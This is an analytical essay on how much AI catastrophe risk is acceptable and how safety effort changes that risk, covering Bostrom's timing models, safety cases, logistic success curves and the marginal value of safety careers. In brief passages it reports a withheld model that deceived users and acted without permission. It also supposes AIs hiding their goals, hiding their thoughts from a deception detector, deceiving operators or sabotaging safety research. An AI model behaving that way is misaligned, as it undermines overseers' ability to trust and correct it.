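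Gan proposes that the laboratory first do only safety research, then follow its original development path. Because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a year later it needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to develop new models at the original pace, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this method works, it reduces the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

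Those results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about how great the danger is and how productive safety research is, neither of which anyone has measured. They do show that AI development can stay within a monthly limit while the total risk is still many times what other industries allow. Gan also distinguishes the danger of running a model, which continues every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing development adds months of danger from running models, and it reduces the danger from training only if people use the time to make the next model safer.

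### Economic arguments for accepting risk

Charles Jones considers a one-time risk of extinction in his slides and an ongoing risk in his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer again depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

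For example, suppose an AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and growth ends when the AI stops. Suppose a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. As people get richer, life becomes worth more relative to further consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss from a 1% risk of death equals the gain from a 10% rise in consumption, and the planner should stop the AI.

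If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, this takes forty years, and the total risk is about 33%. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the square of consumption, it takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%. Small differences in how people value wealth can therefore change the acceptable risk about eightfold.

Here too, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality, because the benefit of extra years of life diminishes more slowly than the benefit of extra spending.

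### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom builds his argument on this possibility. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, a comparison he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. He says a better analogy is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will soon die without it.

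His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever the risk, *p*, is below 97%.

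The result depends on those 1,400 years. The table applies Bostrom's formula to several possible gains in lifespan, with and without a doubling in the quality of life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Highest risk worth taking, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 45 | 11% | 56% |
| 41 | 2% | 51% |

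Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend or improve life should accept a much smaller risk. Even if the 1,400-year figure is right, the calculation doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores how the benefits are distributed and leaves out the option of waiting. It also treats a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years as better than the certainty of living for 40, though few people would take that gamble.

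Bostrom's later calculations include the option of delaying the launch, assuming that the risk falls as safety research advances. The best delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch is better when safety progress is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, and also when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the initial risk is extremely high and barely falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life people could gain.

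Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today. In the note that opens the paper's online post, Bostrom says he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, which gives future generations their full weight. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to deploy AGI from humanity's point of view. As Bostrom describes Binder's model, people should stop waiting when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk.

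With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is presumably far lower. The next table assumes that this extinction risk is 0.1% a year, that the launch risk starts at 20%, and that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years and protects humanity from the other causes.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay for people alive today | Risk at launch | Best delay for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
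|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of its value | None | 20% | About 70 years | 4.7% |
| 20% of its value | 3 years | 10% | 17 years | 0.4% |
| 50% of its value | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7 years | 0.1% |

The two groups can agree on every fact about AI and still differ by decades on when to launch it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire by persuading such an actor to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

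In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly in many cases and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Critics have mostly objected to how people will use the paper. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery metaphor and forget the paper's assumptions. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people alone is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but could be one part of a more plausible view. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can use his figures as release limits without first deciding how much future generations matter.

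### What developers say they require

Developers' published standards describe procedures for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

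*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how the review would work. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

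The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Neither news account mentions a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Two reviewers could both follow the guidelines and still disagree about whether a 1% risk justifies a veto.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, similarly called for a case explaining how the company had "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels".

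A safety standard can stop a release even if it sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the reasons OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the Wall Street Journal. The model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and was more inclined to go ahead with tasks without permission. This comparison shows that the new model was worse in those respects, but not whether the old one was safe enough.

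OpenAI has relied on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework before leaving the company, thinks this whole approach is now too risky. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he believes AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where an occasional human error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Iterative deployment can reveal failures that people survive, but it doesn't protect them on the first critical try.

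### Risks that nobody can measure

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. There are no past superintelligences whose failures we could count. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, much as Byrnes does, that applying engineers' methods to a highly capable AI raises unanswered scientific questions.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and they could end up approving dangerous models. Westover also thinks it is risky to stop only when a model looks too dangerous, because stopping may take longer than expected.

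A company that releases a system without estimating the risk of human extinction is still taking that risk, and uncertainty is not a reason to treat it as small. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is about 2.8%, or more than 200 million expected deaths, and nearly all of it comes from the highest figure. Anyone who wants to show that the release is safe therefore has to rule out the 10%, because refining the lower figures barely changes the average.

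Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state how confident its makers are as well as how safe the system is. Suppose a developer claims that the risk is one in a million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument but think the risk could be 10% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, five thousand times the developer's figure. Meeting a limit of one in a million would require the chance that the argument is wrong to be below one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a new kind of mind.

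Regulators can also set rules that don't require an estimate for each model. As a stopgap, Westover suggests banning companies from using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or limiting the computing power they use for it. An inspector can more easily check whether a company follows such rules than verify a probability. The drawback, as Gan's analysis shows, is that these rules control the pace of development, so the risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

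### Consent

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses the operation, but most of the people a superintelligence might kill would have no say in its release. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum poll objected to the idea of an acceptable p(doom), saying it amounts to asking what share of the world's population a person is willing to kill on average. The commenter thought nobody has the right to decide alone to take such a gamble, however great the possible benefits.

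One respondent pointed out that billions of people may die in the coming decades without AGI, and asked whether the gamble would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it. People who die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. But on many moral views, killing people is different from failing to save them, so people killed by the gamble and people who die during a delay don't have equal claims.

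Requiring everyone's consent would rule out aviation and nuclear power too, since both endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Societies permit them through public institutions that set limits and can punish those who exceed them. Public institutions could do the same for AI, although no government represents everyone a superintelligence could kill, and future generations can't vote.

People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone twenty more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 71%, while someone with sixty years left gains only if it is below 25%. Parents who want their children to grow up might accept far less risk than either figure. Measuring the risk perfectly would not settle what the limit should be, and a company that stands to profit from the release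 is poorly suited to choose it for everyone else.

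## How effort moves the probability of doom

The case for delaying a release, like the case for doing safety work at all, depends on how much another year of that work would lower the risk. Nobody can measure this in advance, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. But simple models show how the value of effort depends on what a person already believes about that difficulty.

### A hidden threshold

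Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the work done before the first critical try exceeds some threshold, and fails otherwise. "Quality" covers everything that helps, including good ideas, careful engineering and time. Suppose also that humanity survives if and only if alignment succeeds, so the probability of doom is the probability that alignment fails.

If people knew the threshold, they could tell whether an extra unit of quality would be decisive or useless. Since they don't, an extra unit raises their estimated chance of success by the probability they assign to the threshold lying within that unit.

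Someone's beliefs about the threshold might form a bell-shaped curve, highest at their best guess and lower on both sides. The logistic distribution is a convenient curve of this kind. If *q* is the quality of the work, *m* is the best guess at the threshold and *s* measures how unsure the person is, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*q* − *m*)/*s*</sup>)

The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e<sup>(*q* − *m*)/*s*</sup>, so the log odds (here with base e) are (*q* − *m*)/*s*. Each unit of quality adds 1/*s* to the log odds and therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, wherever the person thinks the threshold is. This relationship between *p* and *q* is called the logistic success curve.

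A small increase in quality raises the probability in proportion to the slope of the curve, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*. At 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, its highest value. At 1% or 99% it is about 0.01, so the same small increase raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme.

We define one unit of quality as the amount that adds one bit, which doubles the odds. The next table shows ten doublings, starting from 1%.

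| Doublings of the odds | Chance of success | Gain from the latest doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 17.1 |
| 8 | 72.1% | 15.7 |
| 9 | 83.8% | 11.7 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 7.4 |

The early doublings seem to add almost nothing partly because they come first. Suppose ten research groups each double the odds. The first group seems to add one percentage point. Without it, though, the other nine would have reached only 84% instead of 91%, so it made a difference of seven points, as did every other group.

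The claim that doubling a 1% chance is hardly worth the trouble is right only if the 1% already includes the effect of everyone else's future work.

### The drone company

Yudkowsky explained the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* with a story about a start-up. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones", which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone.

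Amber asks Coral, a security professional, to give Mr Topaz some tips. She says that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the countries that need the drones. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. The odds against Mr Topaz might be 1,000,000 to 1. If Coral is very polite and manages to explain a few things without offending him, she might multiply his chances by five, to 200,000 to 1 against. His chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

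But for a project with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways of raising that to 30% or 80%. Advice that multiplied this project's odds by five would raise its chance from 15% to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large as Mr Topaz's.

Coral puts the odds so low because of who is in charge. She thinks a project this new needs someone with the security mindset as a cofounder. An adviser appointed by the investors would have to win an argument over every precaution, and would soon run out of influence. So she tells Amber to give up on what she can't save, and perhaps to find another project with a better leader.

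Even that could backfire, because Mr Topaz may rush if he sees a competitor coming. His chance could then fall by a factor of ten, though it would again round to 0.0% both before and after. A project with even odds would suffer much more, since dividing its odds by ten would cut its chance from 50% to 9%. So a person who thinks the odds are hopeless will see little harm in a mistake that looks disastrous to someone who thinks they are even.

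Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one figure. Real companies can sometimes recover from a bad start. One reader of the dialogue described a large medical-equipment company that put an ordinary developer in charge of security. He hired consultants and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could tell whether a consultant's work was good. So a company can acquire the judgement it lacks, but this one needed years to do it, and Mr Topaz is in a hurry.

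The story also differs from humanity's situation in that Amber can sell her shares and invest in a better company, while humanity has only one Earth. People can still redirect their effort, for instance from advising a developer who ignores them to persuading a government to regulate him.

Karnofsky uses the same curve but puts humanity much higher on it. In *Success without dignity*, he says that people "aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that every improvement helps. He thinks events could go many different ways, which is when extra effort helps most. If the chance of survival is 10%, the low end of his estimate, doubling the odds raises it to 18%. That gain is about eight times the gain from doubling the odds when the chance is 1%.

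### One breakthrough, two estimates of doom

People who disagree about where humanity is on the curve may still agree about how far a piece of research moves it. Christiano made this point in 2022 in response to Yudkowsky's essay, which measured "dignity" in log odds of survival. Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked log odds as a unit.

In Christiano's example, Yudkowsky thinks the risk of doom is 99%, and Christiano thinks it is 20%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of what an AI knows, even when its concepts are alien to people. Both men consider this problem extremely important, and the solution suggests ways to attack other large problems. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10%, and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

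The breakthrough roughly doubles both men's odds of survival. Christiano's go from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's go from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of one bit. They seem to disagree about the breakthrough when the change is measured in risk, because Christiano's probability of doom falls by half and Yudkowsky's by only about a hundredth. Christiano concludes that the real disagreement is mostly about how doomed people were anyway.

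Other people in the discussion offered two illustrations. In one, people trying to open a combination lock in the dark can't see how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3. Everyone can agree that this is 3.32 bits of progress, because it rules out nine-tenths of the combinations. But 100 combinations remain if the lock has three dials, and a billion remain if it has ten.

The other is about survivors of a plane crash at sea, who know the shore is to the west but not how far. An optimist thinks they need to swim a few miles, while a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles and they will drown. The two can still agree on how far they have swum, and that they should keep going west.

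Unlike the swimmers, alignment researchers sometimes disagree about which direction is forward, and using log odds can't settle that. Suppose developers train a model until a detector no longer finds signs of deception. Someone who trusts the detector may count that as a bit of progress. Yudkowsky, who worries that such training teaches a model to hide its thoughts, could count it as a step backwards.

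Christiano's breakthrough reduces the risk by solving a problem. It also suggests that the remaining problems are easier than people had thought, which only corrects their estimate of the risk. If most of the change in estimated risk came from this correction, the solution itself would account for less than one bit of it.

Even if the two sides agreed completely about the bits, they would value the breakthrough differently. It raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points on Christiano's estimates, but by only one on Yudkowsky's. A very confident optimist would gain even less, because halving a 1% risk adds only half a point.

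Bits also shouldn't be maximised for their own sake. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or at 1%. The second plan gives the better chance, 0.55%. But its log odds average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the first, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the first plan, even though humanity is more likely to die under it.

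### How much the shape of the curve matters

The steady gain in log odds follows from assuming a logistic distribution, and nobody has evidence that beliefs about alignment should have that shape. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), the statistical researcher Adam Howes points out that other scales also stretch out the probabilities near 0% and 100%, and that statisticians seem to prefer log odds mostly because the mathematics is convenient. He was looking for a scale on which every step would be worth the same spending, and he wasn't sure that one exists.

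The shape of the distribution matters very much at the ends of the curve but hardly at all in the middle. The next table compares the logistic distribution with a normal distribution, which makes extreme difficulties less likely, and a Cauchy distribution, which makes them much more likely. All three have the same slope at 50%, so a little extra work there changes the probability by about the same amount under each.

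| Chance before one more unit of work | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.02% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

When the chance of survival is 1%, the same unit of work adds almost two percentage points on the normal curve but only about 0.02 on the Cauchy. A pessimist who uses the Cauchy curve thinks the threshold could be enormously far away, so one more unit is very unlikely to reach it. Anyone who claims to know how much effort helps when survival is very unlikely is relying on the shape of the curve's tail, which is the part people know least about.

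A person may also be unsure which curve to use. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 1% chance of survival but thinks there is a one in ten chance that she has misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 50%. Her overall estimate is then 5.9%. A project that would double the odds under either view adds about one percentage point if she is right and almost seventeen if she is wrong, for a weighted average of 2.5 points. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Doubling the odds on her overall estimate would instead give a gain of 5.2 points, about twice the correct answer.

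Odds are also an awkward unit when safety depends on layers of protection. Howes discusses a model in which a disaster has to start, then spread, then kill everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of these stages, so halving any of them halves the total. If the total falls from 2% to 1%, the odds of survival roughly double, a gain of one bit. If it falls from 80% to 40%, they rise sixfold, a gain of 2.6 bits. Defenders who can halve the risk at one stage may therefore raise the log odds of survival more when the danger is high.

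These results apply to a danger that people face once, like the first critical try. They can reverse if the danger returns every year. Howes calculates that permanently halving a yearly extinction risk of 50% extends expected survival from two years to four, while permanently halving a yearly risk of 1% extends it from 100 years to 200. Safety work may therefore become more valuable after humanity gets through the critical try, as long as some yearly risk remains and people can permanently lower it.

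### When difficulty could be almost anything

The logistic model assumes that people can estimate a problem's difficulty and how far off that estimate might be. For some problems, they don't even know the order of magnitude. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives examples such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well.

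Cotton-Barratt also assumes a threshold. The problem stays completely unsolved until people have spent some unknown amount of resources on it, and then they solve it. Instead of a best guess, he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the threshold is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 units as between 10,000 and 100,000. If *x* is the least that could be enough and *y* is the most that could be necessary, the chance of success after spending *z* is

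log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Under this assumption, each doubling of the total effort adds the same number of percentage points. If *y* is a thousand times *x*, a doubling adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about ten points.

Past projects suggest how widely the effort needed for alignment might range. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the work that led to the American Moon landings at roughly 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years. It also gives a rough, AI-generated estimate that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. As an illustration, suppose alignment needs between 3,500 and 3.5 million person-years, with the probability spread evenly over orders of magnitude.

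| Total person-years | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if success hasn't come yet | Gain from one more person-year, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 0% | 10% | 41 in a million |
| 7,000 | 10% | 11% | 21 in a million |
| 35,000 | 33% | 15% | 4.1 in a million |
| 350,000 | 67% | 30% | 0.41 in a million |
| 1,750,000 | 90% | 100% | 0.08 in a million |

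The first doubling costs 3,500 person-years and the last costs 1.75 million, yet each adds ten points. One more person-year is therefore worth ten times as much when the total is 35,000 as when it is 350,000. (A gain of one in a million is a "microdoom", a unit some people use to compare safety projects.)

The third column rises because every failed attempt rules out some of the lower difficulties. This assumes people can tell when they have succeeded. They will know when somebody has built a working fusion reactor, but an AI that hides its goals could persuade them to stop working on alignment before they have solved it.

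The two models have very different implications for a pessimist who puts the chance of success at 1%. If doubling the effort doubles the odds, it raises her estimate by one percentage point. If she thinks the required effort could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, and the total effort has only just entered that range, doubling it adds ten percentage points. But she may also think that the total effort will fall well short of the range, in which case doubling it adds nothing until the total enters the range.

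No real range has such sharp ends. Cotton-Barratt offers the even spread as a rough approximation to a smooth curve, and thinks it can work reasonably well away from the edges. A thousandfold range is also slightly too narrow for the extreme ignorance he has in mind. He suggests that no tenfold range should have a probability above 30%, and here each has 33%. Widening the full range to a factor of about 2,150 would lower that to 30%, and each doubling would then add nine percentage points.

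He discusses a version for people who know even less, taken from work by Fallenstein and Mennen on how hard it is to build general AI. It puts no upper limit on the difficulty, so each further doubling has the same chance of succeeding, however many have failed. Its drawback is that it always leaves a noticeable chance of success in the next minute, though people can often see that they are nowhere near a solution.

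Sometimes people know more about one part of a problem than about the rest. Suppose that aligning an AI requires an idea of unknown difficulty, followed by 1,000 person-years of predictable testing. Then 900 person-years of work can't succeed, even if the idea comes early. Or there might be a slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 person-years, and some chance of finding a quicker one. Most of the chance of success may then depend on getting close to 100,000 person-years, and the effort that finally reaches that total would raise the chance far more than an ordinary doubling of effort.

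Breaking alignment into smaller problems doesn't remove the uncertainty either. According to the Global Priorities Project article, one of the smaller problems may contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others would help very little. Progress may be smoother, though, when averaged over many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt went on to apply the idea to whole research fields, where some problems are much closer to being solved than others and extra work can help with any of them.

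### Time and political will

Safety researchers can increase their total effort by working longer or recruiting more people, so the chance of success depends on how long companies and governments are willing to wait. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a moderately favourable case, which it calls Plan C. In this case, a responsible company leads the race, and its managers will make major sacrifices to guard against AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months.

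The even-spread model gives a rough idea of how much such a delay might help. Suppose three years of work remain before the critical try, at a steady rate, and that they bring the total effort just inside the range of amounts that could be enough. For simplicity, the total counts only work done from now on. If the range again covers a factor of a thousand, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Total work, in years at the present rate | Gain in the chance of success |
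|---|---|---|
| Six more months | 3.5 | 2 points |
| Twice as many researchers for three years | 6 | 10 points |
| Six more months, with AI making the work ten times as fast | 8 | 14 points |
| Ten more years | 13 | 21 points |

These figures are invented, but they show why a few months could be almost useless or very valuable. AI could help most with safety research in the months just before the critical try. The roadmap's safety strategy therefore includes getting good enough safety work out of AI systems, as well as aligning them. If those systems sabotage the research, the extra months could achieve nothing or do harm.

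Political will also affects how developers use the resources they already have. In Gan's scenario, doing the safety research first improved a laboratory's odds of avoiding an irreversible loss of control by about five bits. Few laboratories could make their research several times as productive, but any of them could do the safety research first if rivals and investors allowed it.

### When effort changes nothing

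Two people can both give alignment a 50% chance and disagree about whether more effort matters. One thinks the work will end up close to the threshold for success, so a little more could decide the outcome. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be impossible or so easy that companies will solve it anyway, so more research would make no difference. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) would give both of them the maximum value.

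Impossibility is the easier of her two cases to allow for. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which researchers don't work on because the laws of physics might forbid it. To correct for this, Cotton-Barratt suggested in the discussion of his article that working on a problem with a 50% chance of being solvable has half the value it would have if the problem were known to be solvable.

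Failure should also make people less confident that a solution exists. Suppose they start out 50% sure that alignment is possible and, if it is, spread the effort it might require over a thousandfold range. After a hundred times the minimum effort without success, they should be only 25% sure. Yet the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds has risen from 5% to 7.5%, because if alignment is possible, the effort required must lie in the tenfold range that remains. The next doubling can therefore become more likely to succeed even as people grow more doubtful that a solution exists, though it now takes a hundred times as much effort as the first.

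If other people would solve a problem anyway, extra work only brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing the outcome with the work to the outcome without it. Suppose companies will fix a dangerous fault by 2031 for commercial reasons, and a grant would let researchers fix it by 2030. The grant prevents a catastrophe only if the critical try comes in the year between. If that has a 10% chance of happening, the grant can add at most ten percentage points to the chance of survival, however serious the fault is.

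Good work also achieves nothing if the people running AI projects ignore it. Yudkowsky imagines researchers warning the managers of an AI project that their model may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the warning might be wrong and competitors are close behind. The research that produced the warning could have saved everyone if other people had found a remedy or persuaded the competitors to stop.

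Readers of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* had a similar argument about the drones. One proposed offering rewards to anyone who could break a test version, which would be cheap and easy to get managers to accept. Another replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that don't look important to the person in charge, so Mr Topaz would leave the faults in place even after the attackers found them.

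Suppose a technique would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points if developers used it, and there is a 20% chance that they will. On average, it adds two points. A laboratory could double that by making the technique twice as effective or by raising the chance of its use to 40%. Raising the chance of use may be easier if the obstacle to adoption is a month's delay or a small loss of performance.

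## Whether the expected effect is worth the cost

A technique that adds two percentage points to the chance of survival sounds valuable, but so are many other things that people could do with the same money. Safety work is worth doing if

Δ*p* × *V* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the work reduces the probability of doom, *V* is the value of everything doom would destroy, and *C* is the cost, including whatever else the money and the people could have achieved.

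This test uses the change in the chance of survival, but not the starting chance or the reliability of the AI system. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.1% does as much good as one that raises it from 90% to 90.1%.

A very small reduction in the probability of doom can be enough to justify the cost. If a thirty-year career costs a donor $5 million in salary and support, and the donor could otherwise save a life for every $5,000 given to the best health charities, the career has to save 1,000 lives on average. If doom would kill eight billion people, the career must lower its probability by one in eight million, or an eighth of a microdoom. (One microdoom is 8,000 lives on average.) American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and by that standard an effect 2,000 times smaller would be enough.

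### One more career

A simple model of the effect of one more person working on AI safety uses three guesses: 350 people work in the field, the ideal number would be 100,000, and a field of that size would lower the probability of doom by 20 percentage points. It also assumes that returns diminish logarithmically. On these assumptions, one more career lowers the probability of doom by 49 in a million (49 "microdooms"), which averts almost 400,000 expected deaths.

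The figure of 49 fits a curve on which *N* workers lower the risk by

20 points × ln(1 + *N*) / ln(1 + 100,000)

The field has grown from an earlier count of 350 people to roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in governance, advocacy and similar work. As the field grows, the figures in the table move along the same curve.

| Workers | Total fall in risk (points) | Average per worker (microdooms) | Effect of the next worker (microdooms) |
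|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 | 291 | 49 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 13.2 | 66 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 16 | 1.7 |

The technical half of the field had been growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate in the following year, it would have about 1,330 workers in 2026, and one more worker would avert about 13 microdooms. The headcount is uncertain because it covers organisations that work on safety, so it misses many academics, but it also includes some people whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk.

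Raising the ideal size of the field from 100,000 to ten million only lowers the estimate from 16 microdooms to 11. The assumed 20-point reduction in risk matters much more, because the estimate is proportional to it. Nobody has measured that reduction, and it is possible only if the risk is at least 20% to begin with. The shape of the curve is also a guess, and an odd one at the beginning, where the first person ever to work on AI safety lowers the risk by 1.2 points. With a straight line, where growing from 350 workers to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten points, each new worker averts about 10 microdooms.

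Someone deciding whether to join the field needs to estimate the marginal effect of one more worker. People often make the mistake of dividing what they expect the whole field to achieve by the number of workers, which gives the average effect. With diminishing returns, the marginal effect is smaller, and the last two columns of the table show that at 350 workers it is about a sixth of the average.

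Researchers also differ widely in how much they reduce the risk. In a simulation where 350 researchers lower the risk by ten percentage points and about a tenth of them produce nine-tenths of the effect, the mean is 286 microdooms per person but the median is 31. A newcomer who doesn't know where she will fall in this distribution can reasonably use the mean, but if she later learns that she is an ordinary researcher, she should expect much less. Scaling down the 16 microdooms in the same proportion gives 1.7, which is still about 14,000 lives and easily passes the donor's test.

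### What a sceptic would put in

Inputs that are no less reasonable can give much lower estimates. One such set describes a graduate who expects to work for less than four years before AGI arrives. As a beginner, she does the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of 15,000 such years in the whole field. Each doubling of the field's work cuts the risk by 5% of its value, and there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have done what she does.

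Her effect then depends on the size of the risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, forecasters with strong records gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and specialists gave 3%. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Microdooms she averts | Lives saved among people now alive |
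|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.009 | 75 |
| 3% | 0.07 | 590 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 4,900 |

If her work costs $600,000, it has to save 120 lives to match the health charities. It would save fewer than that at the lowest risk, 0.38%, and enough at the other two. If we count future generations, so that about 90 billion lives are at stake instead of eight billion, it would save more than 800 even at the lowest risk.

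The value of the work also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. Suppose 10,000 researchers work for twenty years and together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. Each averts 0.01 microdooms on average, or 80 deaths. If the catastrophe would come in thirty years, most people alive today would by then have only about ten years left to live, so each researcher saves some 800 years of life, or forty for each year of work. Forty years is about one person's remaining lifetime, roughly what a £3,000 donation saves. Suppose instead that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five points, and the catastrophe would come in ten years. The average researcher then averts 10 microdooms and saves the equivalent of a life every few minutes. Both calculations use averages, so an additional researcher would achieve less.

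These estimates run from about 0.01 to 49 microdooms, and a newcomer can't test by experiment which is closest to the truth. The case for a safety career is strong over most of that range, but someone who thinks the risk is well under 1%, doubts that research helps much, and cares mainly about people now alive can consistently give to malaria charities instead.

### How much a whole country should spend

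Jones applies the same test to an entire economy, using the Covid-19 pandemic as his benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

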